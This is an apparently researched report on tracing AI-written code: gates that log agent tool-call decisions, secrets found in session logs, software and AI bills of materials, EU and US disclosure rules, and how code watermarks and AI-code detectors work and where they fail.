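A gate that treats a missing record as a failure catches some of the remaining problems. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this principle on a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. The service saves each decision before answering and refuses to answer if the save fails. In 70 runs with induced faults such as crashes and frozen databases, totalling 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log. For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions over five runs, but every hash chain still verified.

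The safeguard slows the service, which spent about 45% of its time per decision writing the record at low load. On the laptop Shaw used, one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second, which is enough for most software teams. The developer whose sessions Khan and K S studied made about 125 tool calls a day. If 10,000 such developers worked the same eight hours, they would average about 43 calls a second, though peaks would exceed the limit.

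Shaw's log records decisions about calls, not whether the calls ran. More than 4,500 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting, so the log may contain permission for a call that never ran. Conversely, a call may run without a decision if a system has to keep working during an outage. By default, the product Shaw tested lets calls through when the service is down and leaves a marker for each. A company has to change that setting to block them.

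For code, the gate has to require a record for every commit, including those a person typed. Otherwise an agent's commit with no record looks the same as human work. The record for a human commit would have to state that no agent was involved, and the company would normally have only the developer's word for that.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured the contents and size of the logs from 45 of Khan's own GitHub Copilot sessions at Intel between April and October 2026. The raw logs totaled 76 MB. At that rate, a developer would produce about 170 MB a year, and 10,000 developers would produce under 2 TB, which is cheap to store. Developers who run many agents at once would produce far more.

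The larger drawback is that session logs can contain passwords and access keys. Khan and K S found strings that looked like these in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions. Some of these will be false matches, but 208 closely fitted the format of real access tokens, and these included five distinct tokens. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were prompts Khan had typed. The rest were the agent's messages and the arguments it passed to tools, so telling developers not to paste passwords into prompts would have directly prevented few of them. The sample is one developer using one product, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

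*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log can also contain personal data and unreleased code, which makes it an attractive target. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, includes the prompts, the reasoning and every tool call with its result. TraceLab, another dataset that *AgentLogs* describes, was released with the prompts, tool inputs and agent output removed. A log cleaned this way is of little use for finding out why an agent made a mistake.

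Keeping logs for a short time reduces the risk, but it also makes them less useful as evidence. Claude Code stores its transcripts as plain text on the developer's computer and deletes them after 30 days by default, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a fault appeared three months after a release, the local log that might explain it would be gone under that default. If a signed statement survived, its digest could confirm that a log found in a backup was the original, but nobody can reconstruct a log from its digest.

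Removing secrets later causes a similar problem, because deleting a password from a stored log changes its digest, and a verifier cannot distinguish that from tampering. Secrets therefore have to be removed before anyone computes the digest. Khan and K S's prototype does this by keeping only a hash-chained list of events, such as which file the agent edited and whether the edit succeeded, with no prompts, code or command text. The list took up a fifth of the space of the raw logs, and a search for credentials found none. Such a list could show that Ada's agent had opened the company guidelines before writing the limiter, but not that it had copied a wrong number from them.

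## Software bills of materials and what they say about AI

A company's session logs and attestations usually stay inside the company. Its customers are more likely to receive a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. SBOMs have no standard field yet for recording that AI wrote part of the code, and the main European and American rules on SBOMs do not call for one. An SBOM still seems the obvious place to tell buyers this, because governments already ask for SBOMs and many programs can make and read them.

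### What an SBOM lists

Most programs contain far more borrowed code than code written for them. Suppose the shop whose order export Lena wrote also has a search service in Java, which keeps its activity log with Log4j, a free library that a great many Java programs use. The shop's SBOM would include an entry like this one, in the CycloneDX format:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "group": "org.apache.logging.log4j",
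  "name": "log4j-core",
  "version": "2.14.1",
  "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1",
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, identifies the package, its version and the public collection it came from, in this case Maven, which is for Java. A separate part of the file lists the dependencies between components. The SBOM would also list openpyxl, a Python library that Lena's export uses to write spreadsheets, and the shop program itself, with the shop's owner as its producer. It would not list `export.py`, because those 120 lines are part of the shop program, and the file would not show that Claude wrote most of them.

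CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Its main alternative, SPDX, comes from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) counts a third format, SWID tags, among the leading ones. But the current guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), drops SWID because it is not widely used.

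Tools generate SBOMs by reading the package lists that developers keep with their source code, monitoring the build as it fetches packages, or examining the finished program. The results can differ by stage, since a developer's list may allow "version 3.1 or later" and the build determines the exact version. CISA therefore wants each SBOM to record the stage at which it was generated.

The main reason to keep SBOMs is to find out which products contain a faulty library. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j that let an attacker run commands on a server by getting the library to record a specially written line of text. A company with an SBOM for each of its 40 products could search them for affected versions of `log4j-core` and list the products containing them within minutes. Without SBOMs, the company had to ask every team, and some teams did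 not know they used Log4j because it had arrived inside another package.

CISA wants an SBOM to cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies, so that a customer who does not find a faulty library in it can conclude that the product is unaffected. Finding the library does not prove that the product is affected, because the product may never use the faulty part. Producers can publish a separate notice, in a format such as VEX, to tell customers whether the flaw affects the product.

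### Where AI authorship could go

SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.7 have no field meant for recording AI authorship, but a determined supplier could record it in other fields.

| Format | Field | Intended content | Use for AI authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3 | `createdBy`, `createdUsing` | Who made the SBOM entry, and with which tool | None, since it describes the entry and not the code |
| SPDX 3 | `originatedBy` | The person, organisation or software agent that a component came from | Could name a coding agent |
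| SPDX 3 | `usesTool` | A tool used at some stage, such as development | Could name a coding agent, but not what it wrote |
| SPDX 3 | `Snippet` | A range of lines within a file | Could hold a line-by-line split |
| CycloneDX | `authors` | Names and contact details of the people who wrote a component | Could hold "Claude", in a field meant for people |
| CycloneDX | `pedigree` | A component's ancestors, patches and commits | Would carry any trailer in a commit message |
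| CycloneDX | `formulation` | The workflows and tasks that produced a component | Could describe an agent session |
| CycloneDX | `properties` | Any name and value | Could hold anything, for readers who know the name |

In SPDX 3, a supplier could record Lena's file almost as precisely as Git AI does. The supplier would list `export.py` as a file, mark lines 1 to 40 and 61 to 90 as snippets, and name Claude, entered as a software agent, as their origin. For lines 41 to 60, the supplier could name both Claude and Lena. But another supplier could put the same information in `usesTool`, and a third could write it in a comment, so a customer searching all three SBOMs for AI-written code would need to know how each supplier records it.

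Readers could also mistake the fields about the SBOM itself for information about who wrote the software. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates, the core required part of an SPDX document is its creation information, which identifies the document. The creation information would name the ordinary tool that listed a program's packages even if an agent wrote the whole program, and it could name an agent that compiled the list even if people wrote the program.

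The "component producer" field that CISA asks for doesn't fit either. It names one organisation, partly so that customers know whom to contact about a security problem. For the shop program, the producer is the shop's owner. Listing Anthropic instead would send customers to a company that has never seen the shop's code.

CycloneDX's `pedigree` field comes closest to the records that developers already make. It can list commits with their authors, committers and messages, including any `Assisted-by: LLM` trailer in a message. Suppliers mostly use it for libraries they have modified, where a handful of commits covers the changes. The shop's own history might run to 30,000 commits, far too many to ship with every release.

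### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, lists the models and datasets inside a product. It does not record which of the product's code an AI wrote. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies work with the European Commission, published a list of minimum elements for AIBOMs. The list has 50 elements in seven groups. For each model, they include a name, version, producer, hash, licence and description of its training. For each dataset, they include its origin, its licence and whether it holds personal data. The working group did not make any of the elements mandatory.

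If the shop added a chat window in which a language model answers customers' questions, the AIBOM would list that model even if people had written all the surrounding code. According to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for checking AIBOMs automatically, CycloneDX would record the model as a component of the type `machine-learning-model`, with an attached model card that briefly describes it. Lena's export runs without any model, so it doesn't belong in the AIBOM, even though Claude wrote most of the file.

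Readers can also confuse the two facts. If the chat window runs on a Claude model, a search of the shop's bill of materials for "Claude" will find one entry, for the chat window. Someone looking for code that Claude wrote would then look in the wrong part of the product and miss the export.

The G7 elements come closest to addressing authorship in their treatment of synthetic training data, meaning data that a program generated. They include the methods used to create that data, but nothing similar for code. Their entry for infrastructure covers tools that the AI system uses, not tools that people used to build it. Kainan and Hershman likewise argue that an AIBOM can name a model but still describes what a product is made of, not the process that changed it.

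### What the law asks for

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the strongest legal reason to make SBOMs. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from operating systems to smart door locks. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format. Breaking the Act's security requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

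The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the packages the product uses directly. An SBOM that met this minimum could omit Log4j if it came into the shop inside another package. Manufacturers need not publish the SBOM or give it to customers, but they must show it to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, if the authority gives reasons and needs it to check compliance.

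The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for an incident. The duty covers products sold before the Act's main rules begin. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but applies only to problems the manufacturer knows about, so nobody has to search old products for undiscovered flaws.

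None of these duties requires disclosing whether AI wrote the code. The technical documentation must describe a product's design, development and production. An authority could perhaps read that as covering a process in which agents write most of the code, but this is not in the text. The Commission can specify the format and contents of the SBOM through secondary rules under the Act, so it could add an authorship field without a new act of parliament. The Act deals with security, and a separate directive on product liability governs compensation for damage.

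CISA's guidance covers components in more detail but has no field for the person or tool that wrote the code. It was published on 29 July 2026, with 17 partner agencies from 14 countries as co-authors, and replaced a list from 2021. It sets out 17 data fields, ten of them new. Nine describe the SBOM, including the tool that made it, and eight describe the components. A short passage on AI says that AI systems may need extra elements but adds none. The document also states that it creates no new requirements.

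In a footnote, CISA treats code that a developer has copied from another project as a dependency. It suggests listing the code as if it were a renamed copy of that project, so that later security warnings about the original also lead to the copy. An agent that opens a library's file during a session and pastes a function into the shop's code has created such a dependency, and somebody with the session log could list it. The suggestion does not help with a function that a model produces from its training.

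The US government no longer requires federal agencies to obtain a declaration called the Common Form from software suppliers before using certain products, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The form was a company's own statement about its development practices rather than a signed record of a particular commit. Suppliers declared, among other things, that they kept provenance data for their internal code and third-party components as far as feasible. The form did not mention AI, but a supplier whose agents wrote most of its code would have had to consider what the declaration meant for that code.

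OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a White House budget office memorandum issued on 23 January, rescinded the policy. It called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to judge its own risks. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software. They may keep using the form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, that SBOM must cover the system actually running. A supplier can therefore face an SBOM requirement at one agency but not at another. The memorandum does not mention AI-written code.

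### How complete and accurate SBOMs are

SBOMs came into use several years before AI provenance records, so their history gives some idea of what to expect. Stephen Hendrick's *The State of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) and Cybersecurity Readiness* (2022), written for the Linux Foundation, reports a 2021 survey of 412 organisations in which 47% said they were producing or using SBOMs. For *Wild SBOMs* (2025), Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli searched more than 94 million public code repositories and found about 78,000 different SBOM files, fewer than one for every thousand repositories. That count understates SBOM use because many companies make their SBOMs at release and store them elsewhere, while the survey probably overstates it because organisations described their own practices. Neither source shows how many organisations had ever searched an SBOM for a faulty component.

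Different tools also produce different lists for the same program. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects. All four left out dependencies, and their lists were inconsistent. Some of this comes from simple choices about how to record versions. If Lena's project requires "openpyxl 3.1 or later", one tool may skip the package because it has no exact version, another may record the range, and another may look up the newest release. Each choice is defensible, but a search for openpyxl 3.1.2 would give a different result in each list.

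These differences affect the security work that SBOMs support. In *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* (2024), O'Donoghue, Boles and colleagues made SBOMs for 2,313 packaged programs, using two generators and both main formats, and scanned the SBOMs for known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities found varied widely with the generator and the format, so a company could change its apparent exposure by changing its SBOM tool.

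Yu and colleagues showed that an attacker can also deliberately hide a package by writing a project's dependency list so that the installer fetches the package but the SBOM generator misses it. A signature does not help, because the tool signs the incomplete list it produced. CISA has added a field for the SBOM author's signature but leaves the accuracy and completeness of the contents outside its scope.

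All this happened even though the question of what is in a program has a right answer. A library is either in the finished program or not, and anyone who doubts an SBOM can run a second generator or, as CISA suggests, examine the program itself for components the SBOM left out. An SBOM made late is therefore still useful. Authorship is harder to define and to check. The tools that count AI lines define them differently, so even perfect versions would disagree about Lena's file. The finished shop program contains openpyxl but no trace of who typed `export.py`. Even a better tool could not recover that later with any certainty, so authorship generally has to be recorded on the day the code is written.

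### Arguments over an authorship field

A supplier could tell buyers about AI authorship through the SBOM, which already leaves the repository. Trailers and Git notes stay behind when a company ships only the finished program. A field in the SBOM would go out with each release, and buyers could search it with the software they already use for vulnerabilities. Authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act could also ask for it. Supplying them with incorrect information can bring a fine of up to €5 million or 1% of turnover, so a false entry would carry a risk that a false trailer does not.

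The licence field is a precedent for recording AI use. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2021 list did not include licences, but CISA's 2026 list does. SBOM tools can fill the field in because many open-source maintainers already declare a licence in their package's description, which the tools copy. If the public package collections asked maintainers about AI in the same way, SBOM tools could copy that answer too. CISA's rule on missing information would also help, because it requires SBOM authors to distinguish between what they don't know and what they are withholding. A buyer could then tell whether a supplier had no records or had refused to answer.

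But buyers would probably learn very little from a plain yes-or-no field. Suppose 299 of the 300 entries in the shop's SBOM are other people's packages. The shop would have to mark those "unknown" until their maintainers provided an answer. Its own program would get a "yes", but so would nearly every product from a company whose programmers use coding agents, so the answers wouldn't change a buyer's decision.

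A percentage of AI-written lines would be more informative but less reliable, because two suppliers with identical habits could report very different shares if they counted edited lines differently, and the buyer could not check either figure. It is also unclear what a buyer should do on learning that a component is 80% AI-written. A buyer who finds a vulnerable version of Log4j can install a fix, but the share of AI-written lines does not identify a fault or suggest a repair.

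Suppliers also have reasons to leave the field blank. Marking a module as AI-written would show competitors where the supplier's copyright claim was weakest. Some suppliers would also fear that buyers would treat "AI-written" as a warning, whatever the quality of the code. If most suppliers chose "withheld", the field would create work for everyone without providing any information.

A more basic objection is that the shop's owner, as the producer, answers for `export.py` whether Lena, Claude or a contractor wrote it. A buyer with a complaint needs the owner's name, which the SBOM already gives. This is a good reason not to list the model as the producer, but a weaker reason to record nothing about it, because the owner may need to know which model wrote the file if that model turns out to repeat a mistake.

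Linking to the signed provenance records would avoid several of these problems. CISA allows a component's identifiers to include the hash of a commit, and CycloneDX lets an entry point to an outside attestation. The shop's entry could include the hash of the commit the owner built the release from and a link to the signed records behind it. The owner would keep the records of who wrote which lines and could show them to an authority or to a customer whose contract gave it access. For open-source packages, whose history is public, readers could use the commit hash alone to find any trailers the project keeps.

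The link is only as useful as the records it leads to, so a customer who followed it to a commit with no trailer would be no better informed. Still, adding it would be a modest change to existing formats, and it would not require anyone to agree first on what counts as an AI-written line.

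## Watermarks and detectors for AI-written code

When a commit has no trailer, note or attestation, anyone checking whether AI wrote it has only the code itself to examine. A model's provider can prepare for this by embedding a watermark, a statistical pattern, in the model's output during generation. Without a watermark, the remaining option is a detector, a program that estimates from the code alone whether AI wrote it. Both can work on code pasted from a browser or another repository, which lacks the coding tools' records.

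### How a text watermark works

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one at random, with high-scoring tokens much more likely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known watermark in 2023. It changes the scores before the pick. A secret key and the preceding token seed a random number generator, which labels a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary "green" and the rest "red". The software then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) explains that, as a result, most of the tokens the software picks are green.

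A reader notices nothing, because the split into green and red changes with every preceding token. Someone who has the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens. Text without the watermark should be green about as often as chance predicts, and the test measures how far a passage departs from that:

```
z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))
```

T is the number of tokens scored, and g is the number of those that are green. The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the green count.

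With γ set to 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A passage with 90 green tokens has a z of about 6.5, which would almost never occur by chance. A tester might set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about once in 30,000 tests.

*MATRIX* (2026) describes a simpler test that compares the share of green tokens with a fixed threshold. This test can mislead because it ignores passage length. A 20-token passage with the same 45% green share as the 200-token one has a z of only 2.1.

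The once-in-30,000 figure assumes that each token's colour is drawn independently. But code often repeats itself, and the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. If a file contains one phrase 30 times, a naive count includes the same few colours 30 times and can make unmarked code look marked. A careful tester therefore counts each distinct pair only once.

### Why code has little room for a mark

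After `else` at the start of a line, Python requires a colon. Suppose the model gives the colon a probability of 99.9%, the colon is red, and a wrong token with the other 0.1% is green. Adding 2 to the green token's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises its chance to roughly 0.7%. The model still nearly always picks the colon, so this position contributes almost nothing to the watermark, and when the model picks the wrong token, the program won't run. By contrast, if the model is equally likely to name a variable `total` or `amount` and only one of them is green, the same boost raises the green name's chance from 50% to 88%.

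Suppose syntax and context fix 160 of the 200 tokens and leave 40 free. The free tokens are green 45% of the time, as in the first passage, which gives 18 green tokens. The fixed tokens are green 25% of the time by chance, which gives another 40. The total is 58, only 8 more than the 50 expected by chance.

| What the tester scores | Tokens scored | Green expected by chance | Green found | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
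| Ordinary text | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Code, every token | 200 | 50 | 58 | 1.3 |
| Code, free tokens only | 40 | 10 | 18 | 2.9 |
| Longer code, free tokens only | 75 | about 19 | about 34 | 4.0 |

Unmarked text reaches a z of 1.3 about one time in ten. Scoring only the free tokens gives a better result because the fixed ones add noise and no signal, but 40 free tokens are still too few to reach the threshold, which takes about 75. If one token in five is free, that means about 375 tokens of code, or some 40 lines at ten tokens a line. Scoring every token would take about 1,875. Even with the better method, a watermark can identify a generated file, but a three-line fix is too short.

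A person's edits can weaken the evidence of a watermark, as in Lena's `export.py`. With ten tokens a line and one free token in five, as before, Claude's original 90 lines would have 180 free tokens and a z of about 6.2. The finished file has 240 free tokens, of which 140 are in the 70 lines that Lena left alone. If her edits removed the pattern from the other 20 lines, z for the whole file falls to about 4.2, just above the threshold. If she had written another 50 lines herself, z would have fallen to 3.5, and the test would have missed 70 lines of Claude's code. A score above the threshold also shows only that a marked model wrote some of the file. A tester could score parts of the file separately to find which, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

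### Watermarks designed for code

The 2023 paper *Who Wrote this Code?* introduced SWEET, which adds the watermark only where the model has a real choice of next token. It measures this by entropy, which is zero when the next token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. In natural-log units, a 90-to-10 split between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. SWEET boosts green tokens only at positions above an entropy threshold, and the tester scores only those positions.

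The threshold affects both how often the code is correct and how easily the mark is detected. At zero, SWEET is the same as the original method. As the threshold rises, SWEET marks fewer tokens, and the model's performance on programming tasks approaches that of the unmarked model. Detection improves at first, because the fixed tokens are no longer counted, and then declines because too few marked tokens remain. In a case study, *Invisible Entropy* (2025) found that a threshold of 0.3 tended to make the code wrong and one of 1.2 made the mark harder to detect, while 0.6 kept the code correct and the mark detectable. At 0.6, a 90-to-10 choice between two tokens is left unmarked and an even choice is marked. The paper also offers an algorithm for choosing the threshold, which users of earlier methods had to tune by hand.

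A tester can also detect a watermark without setting an entropy threshold. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* weights each token in proportion to its entropy, which improved detection on low-entropy text such as code. A token chosen from two equally likely options counts about twice as much as one from a 90-to-10 choice, and a colon required by the syntax counts for almost nothing.

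Entropy-based tests are harder to run than the original test because the tester has to run a model over the code again to find out how predictable each token was. A provider that wanted to test old code would therefore have to keep the old model available as well as the key. The tester also normally doesn't have the prompt, which affected the model's choices, so SWEET approximates it by putting a general request for code in front of the sample.

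A plain watermark shows only whether a particular provider's software generated the text. *SynMark* (October 2026) embeds an 8-bit message, which can take 256 values. That is enough to number a provider's model versions, so a company looking for code from one faulty version could in principle read the version from the code itself. However, 256 values are far too few to identify individual users or sessions.

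SynMark's mark is also designed to survive ordinary edits. In the Kirchenbauer method, the colours depend on the exact preceding token, so renaming a variable changes the colours of whatever follows it. SynMark is trained on pairs of programs that do the same thing but are written differently, and it bases the colours partly on the meaning of the code so far. On all three models tested, it recovered the message more reliably than rival methods, including after renaming and random edits that didn't change what the program did. It also had a higher Pass@1, the share of programming tasks that a model solves on the first attempt, than the other watermarked models. SWEET's results suggest that its Pass@1 is still likely to be lower than an unmarked model's.

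Other methods add the mark after the code is finished, by making small changes to names and structure that don't affect what the program does. *MATRIX* describes this as pairing a list of possible changes with a string of bits. The marking tool makes each change whose bit is 1 and skips the rest. In Lena's file, one bit might decide between `total = total + price` and `total += price`. Ten such places would hold 1,024 different messages. The provider can run the program's tests after adding the mark and discard any change that breaks it, which is impossible while the code is still half written.

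*CLASP* (2025) reviews earlier methods of this type. SrcMarker combined fixed rules with neural networks, ACW used hand-designed changes, and CodeMark trained a model to rename variables. According to the review, these methods still had difficulty being robust, carrying a long enough message and working without training all at once. *CLASP* proposes having a language model make the changes, which avoids writing separate rules for each programming language.

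The weak point of all these methods is how long a mark lasts in a working codebase. Renaming variables reduced detection in SWEET's tests, though SWEET still did better than the original method. *RoCoMark* (2026), from November, reports that existing marks often fail after a language model rewrites finished code, leaving the provider unable to read the message. It attributes this to training the programs that add the marks without realistic rewrites. Its remedy is aimed at deliberate attacks, but developers also routinely ask agents to tidy or restructure old code, so a mark may become unreadable within months through ordinary maintenance.

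A missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the code, because anyone who runs a model with publicly available weights decides whether to watermark its output.

### Who can add and read a mark

Detecting a green-token watermark requires its key, which the model's provider normally holds. An auditor with code from five AI tools might therefore have to send the code to five companies for testing. Publishing the keys would solve that problem but would also let people forge the watermarks.

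Adding the mark requires access to the model's token scores before the software picks a token. A company that builds a code editor on another firm's model usually receives only the finished text. In 2026 BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected to European rules on marking text, arguing that such companies cannot watermark it without access to the inference layer, the software that runs the model. They could still put a mark in the names and structure of the finished code, or rely on the model's provider to add a watermark.

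### How detectors work and where they fail

A detector needs no key and no help from the provider. Many detectors for ordinary text measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to assign higher probability to AI-generated text than to human writing. Predictability is a weaker signal in code, because much of every programmer's code is predictable. The 160 fixed tokens in the example above would look the same whoever typed them. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven text detectors on code and found that they had serious difficulty, although they had done well on natural language. The study got better overall performance by combining several of them than by using any one alone.

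Detectors built for code usually learn from samples labelled as human or AI. Software converts each sample into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns to separate the two groups. It might pick up on how often comments appear, how long names are, and how uniformly a program handles errors, all of which vary between models and between programmers.

*MultiAIGCD* (2025) tested such classifiers on a programming language absent from their training data. Their scores fell, and fell sharply for Go. The paper suggests this may be because language models were trained on much more Python and Java than Go. *Droid* (2025), whose collection has more than a million samples from 43 models in seven languages, found better transfer between related languages and between types of programming. But most existing detectors struggled with code that a model had refined, and were "almost entirely unusable" on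 AI code deliberately made to look human.

AI agents often refine code that engineers wrote, and those engineers may still hold copyright in part of it. A detector that cannot reliably distinguish such code from wholly generated code is little help with a copyright registration.

Published accuracy figures tend to overstate how well detectors work in practice. A typical study trains a detector on code from a few models and tests it on other code from the same models. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that such results are too optimistic, because in practice detectors are used on models, languages and kinds of code that were not in their training data. The benchmark has two million samples from 77 models in nine languages, arranged to test detectors under these conditions. New models appear every few months, so the code a company most wants to identify is likely to come from a model its detector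 was not trained on. The detector then has to be retrained, whereas a watermark test works on a new model as soon as its provider turns the watermark on.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about half of the commits it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written commits and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A project that discourages AI runs it on 1,000 commits, of which 50 are AI-written. The detector flags 45 of the AI-written commits and about 48 of the 950 human ones, so fewer than half of the flagged commits are AI-written. A maintainer who treated each flag as proof would make about 48 false accusations.

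A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more AI code. If the same detector at that setting caught half of the AI-written commits and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 25 AI-written commits and about five human-written ones. Most flags would be right, but it would miss the other 25 AI-written commits.

When AI writes most of the code, the detector's main error is missing AI-written commits. If 800 of the 1,000 commits are AI-written, the original setting gives 720 correct flags and only ten false ones, so a flag is nearly always right. But 80 of the 270 unflagged commits are also AI-written, so a company that used the detector to show which commits its engineers had written would be wrong about 30% of them.

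A watermark test with a threshold of 4 would raise far fewer false alarms. Among 950 human commits, the expected number flagged would be 0.03, if each commit were long enough to test and the colours were independent. But the test would miss every AI-written commit that had no watermark or was too short.

### Estimating AI's share of code on GitHub

The same detector can be unreliable on single commits and still useful for counting them. In the first example it flags about 9.25% of the commits, although AI wrote only 5%. Someone who knows its error rates can correct the total:

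```
true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
           = (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%)
           = 5%
```

The correction gives the right share of AI-written commits only if the error rates are known, and it doesn't show which commits those are. If the detector flagged 8% of human commits but the analyst believed it flagged 5%, the corrected estimate would be about 8.4%, well above the true share of 5%.

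The best-known count of this kind is *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in early 2026. The researchers trained a neural classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions by developers in the United States, whose lead over other countries was shrinking, and that AI had raised developers' quarterly output, measured by their online code contributions, by 3.6%. *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, puts the US share at 5% in 2022 and 29% in early 2025, against 12% in China. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

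An earlier version of the study, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), used a larger sample of 80 million commits by 200,000 developers. It estimated the December 2024 share at 30.1% for the US, 24.3% for Germany and 23.2% for France. The US estimate barely changed between samples, which is mildly reassuring, but both versions rely on the same approach, so a fault in the classifier could affect them equally.

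The data in the earlier version begin in 2018, before AI coding tools were in wide use, so nearly every function the classifier flags in code from those years must be a false alarm. These flags help estimate the false alarm rate, but not how many AI-written functions the classifier misses in later code, especially code from models released after its training.

The 29% figure is already dated. It covers only Python code on GitHub at about the time Anthropic launched its coding agent, and it excludes companies' private repositories. It can't be compared directly with Google's 75%, which counts all new code at one company more than a year later. Its advantage over the company figures is that the researchers applied one method to many developers in several countries and didn't rely on self-reports. Tracking the spread of AI across an industry is probably the best use of a detector.

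### Marking duties in the EU and California

Neither the European Union nor California requires AI providers to watermark source code, though the EU considered it. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. This covered code only if code counted as "text". In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) published the first draft of a code of practice on marking, which classed software code as "a specific type of AI-generated text" and included a request for advice on how to mark it.

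In its May draft of the guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) put source code on a list of exclusions. The draft defines text as a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and interpret, which seems to describe source code well. But the Commission reasoned that Article 50(2) exists to protect people from deception, and does not target content that is unrelated to that aim and that people are not meant to interpret, verify or act on.

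The last part of this reasoning doesn't fit code very well, because a reviewer interprets a patch, verifies it and acts on it. The part about deception is more convincing. The law on AI transparency was written to address the Commission's concerns about misinformation, fraud and impersonation, not to help software auditors, and marking a sorting routine would do little about those concerns.

The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 20 July 2026 and kept the exclusion for code, which Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes as broadly defined. Article 50 has applied since 2 August. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking output. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These dates matter to a coding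 agent's provider only for the other text the agent produces.

The law firm William Fry, in *Part 1* of its commentary on the draft guidelines, thinks the exclusion probably covers comments inside the code but not separate documentation. If Claude wrote Lena's export and a two-page user guide for it, Anthropic might have to mark the guide but not the program. A narrow exemption also applies to some business and industrial uses. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's highest court could still decide that "text" includes source code.

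The European Commission's finished *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 50. It commits them to watermarking free-form text (plain text with no file format around it) of at least 200 tokens. Its drafters chose that limit because current techniques offer at least basic reliability from about that length. They accepted that marks in free-form text may be less reliable than others, and let providers restrict the tool that reads them to verified experts such as regulators and researchers.

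The limit would have been too low for source code. In the worked example, 200 tokens of ordinary text gave a z of 6.5, while 200 tokens of code gave 2.9 at best. The drafters were also sceptical of forensic detection, their term for detectors that work without a mark. Such detectors were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's standards, though signatories may offer one as an extra. The code of practice also treats logs of generated output as a useful supplement that is not sufficient by itself.

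By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to test output from different providers, for instance by sharing a detection service or adding a public signpost that shows which provider's tool to use. The same arrangement would help an auditor with code from five AI tools, but providers are not required to extend it to code.

California's AI Transparency Act doesn't cover code either. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the first duties took effect. An October 2025 amendment had postponed them from 1 January. Providers must offer a free detection tool and add disclosures about origin, but under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, the tool need only work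 for images, video and audio.

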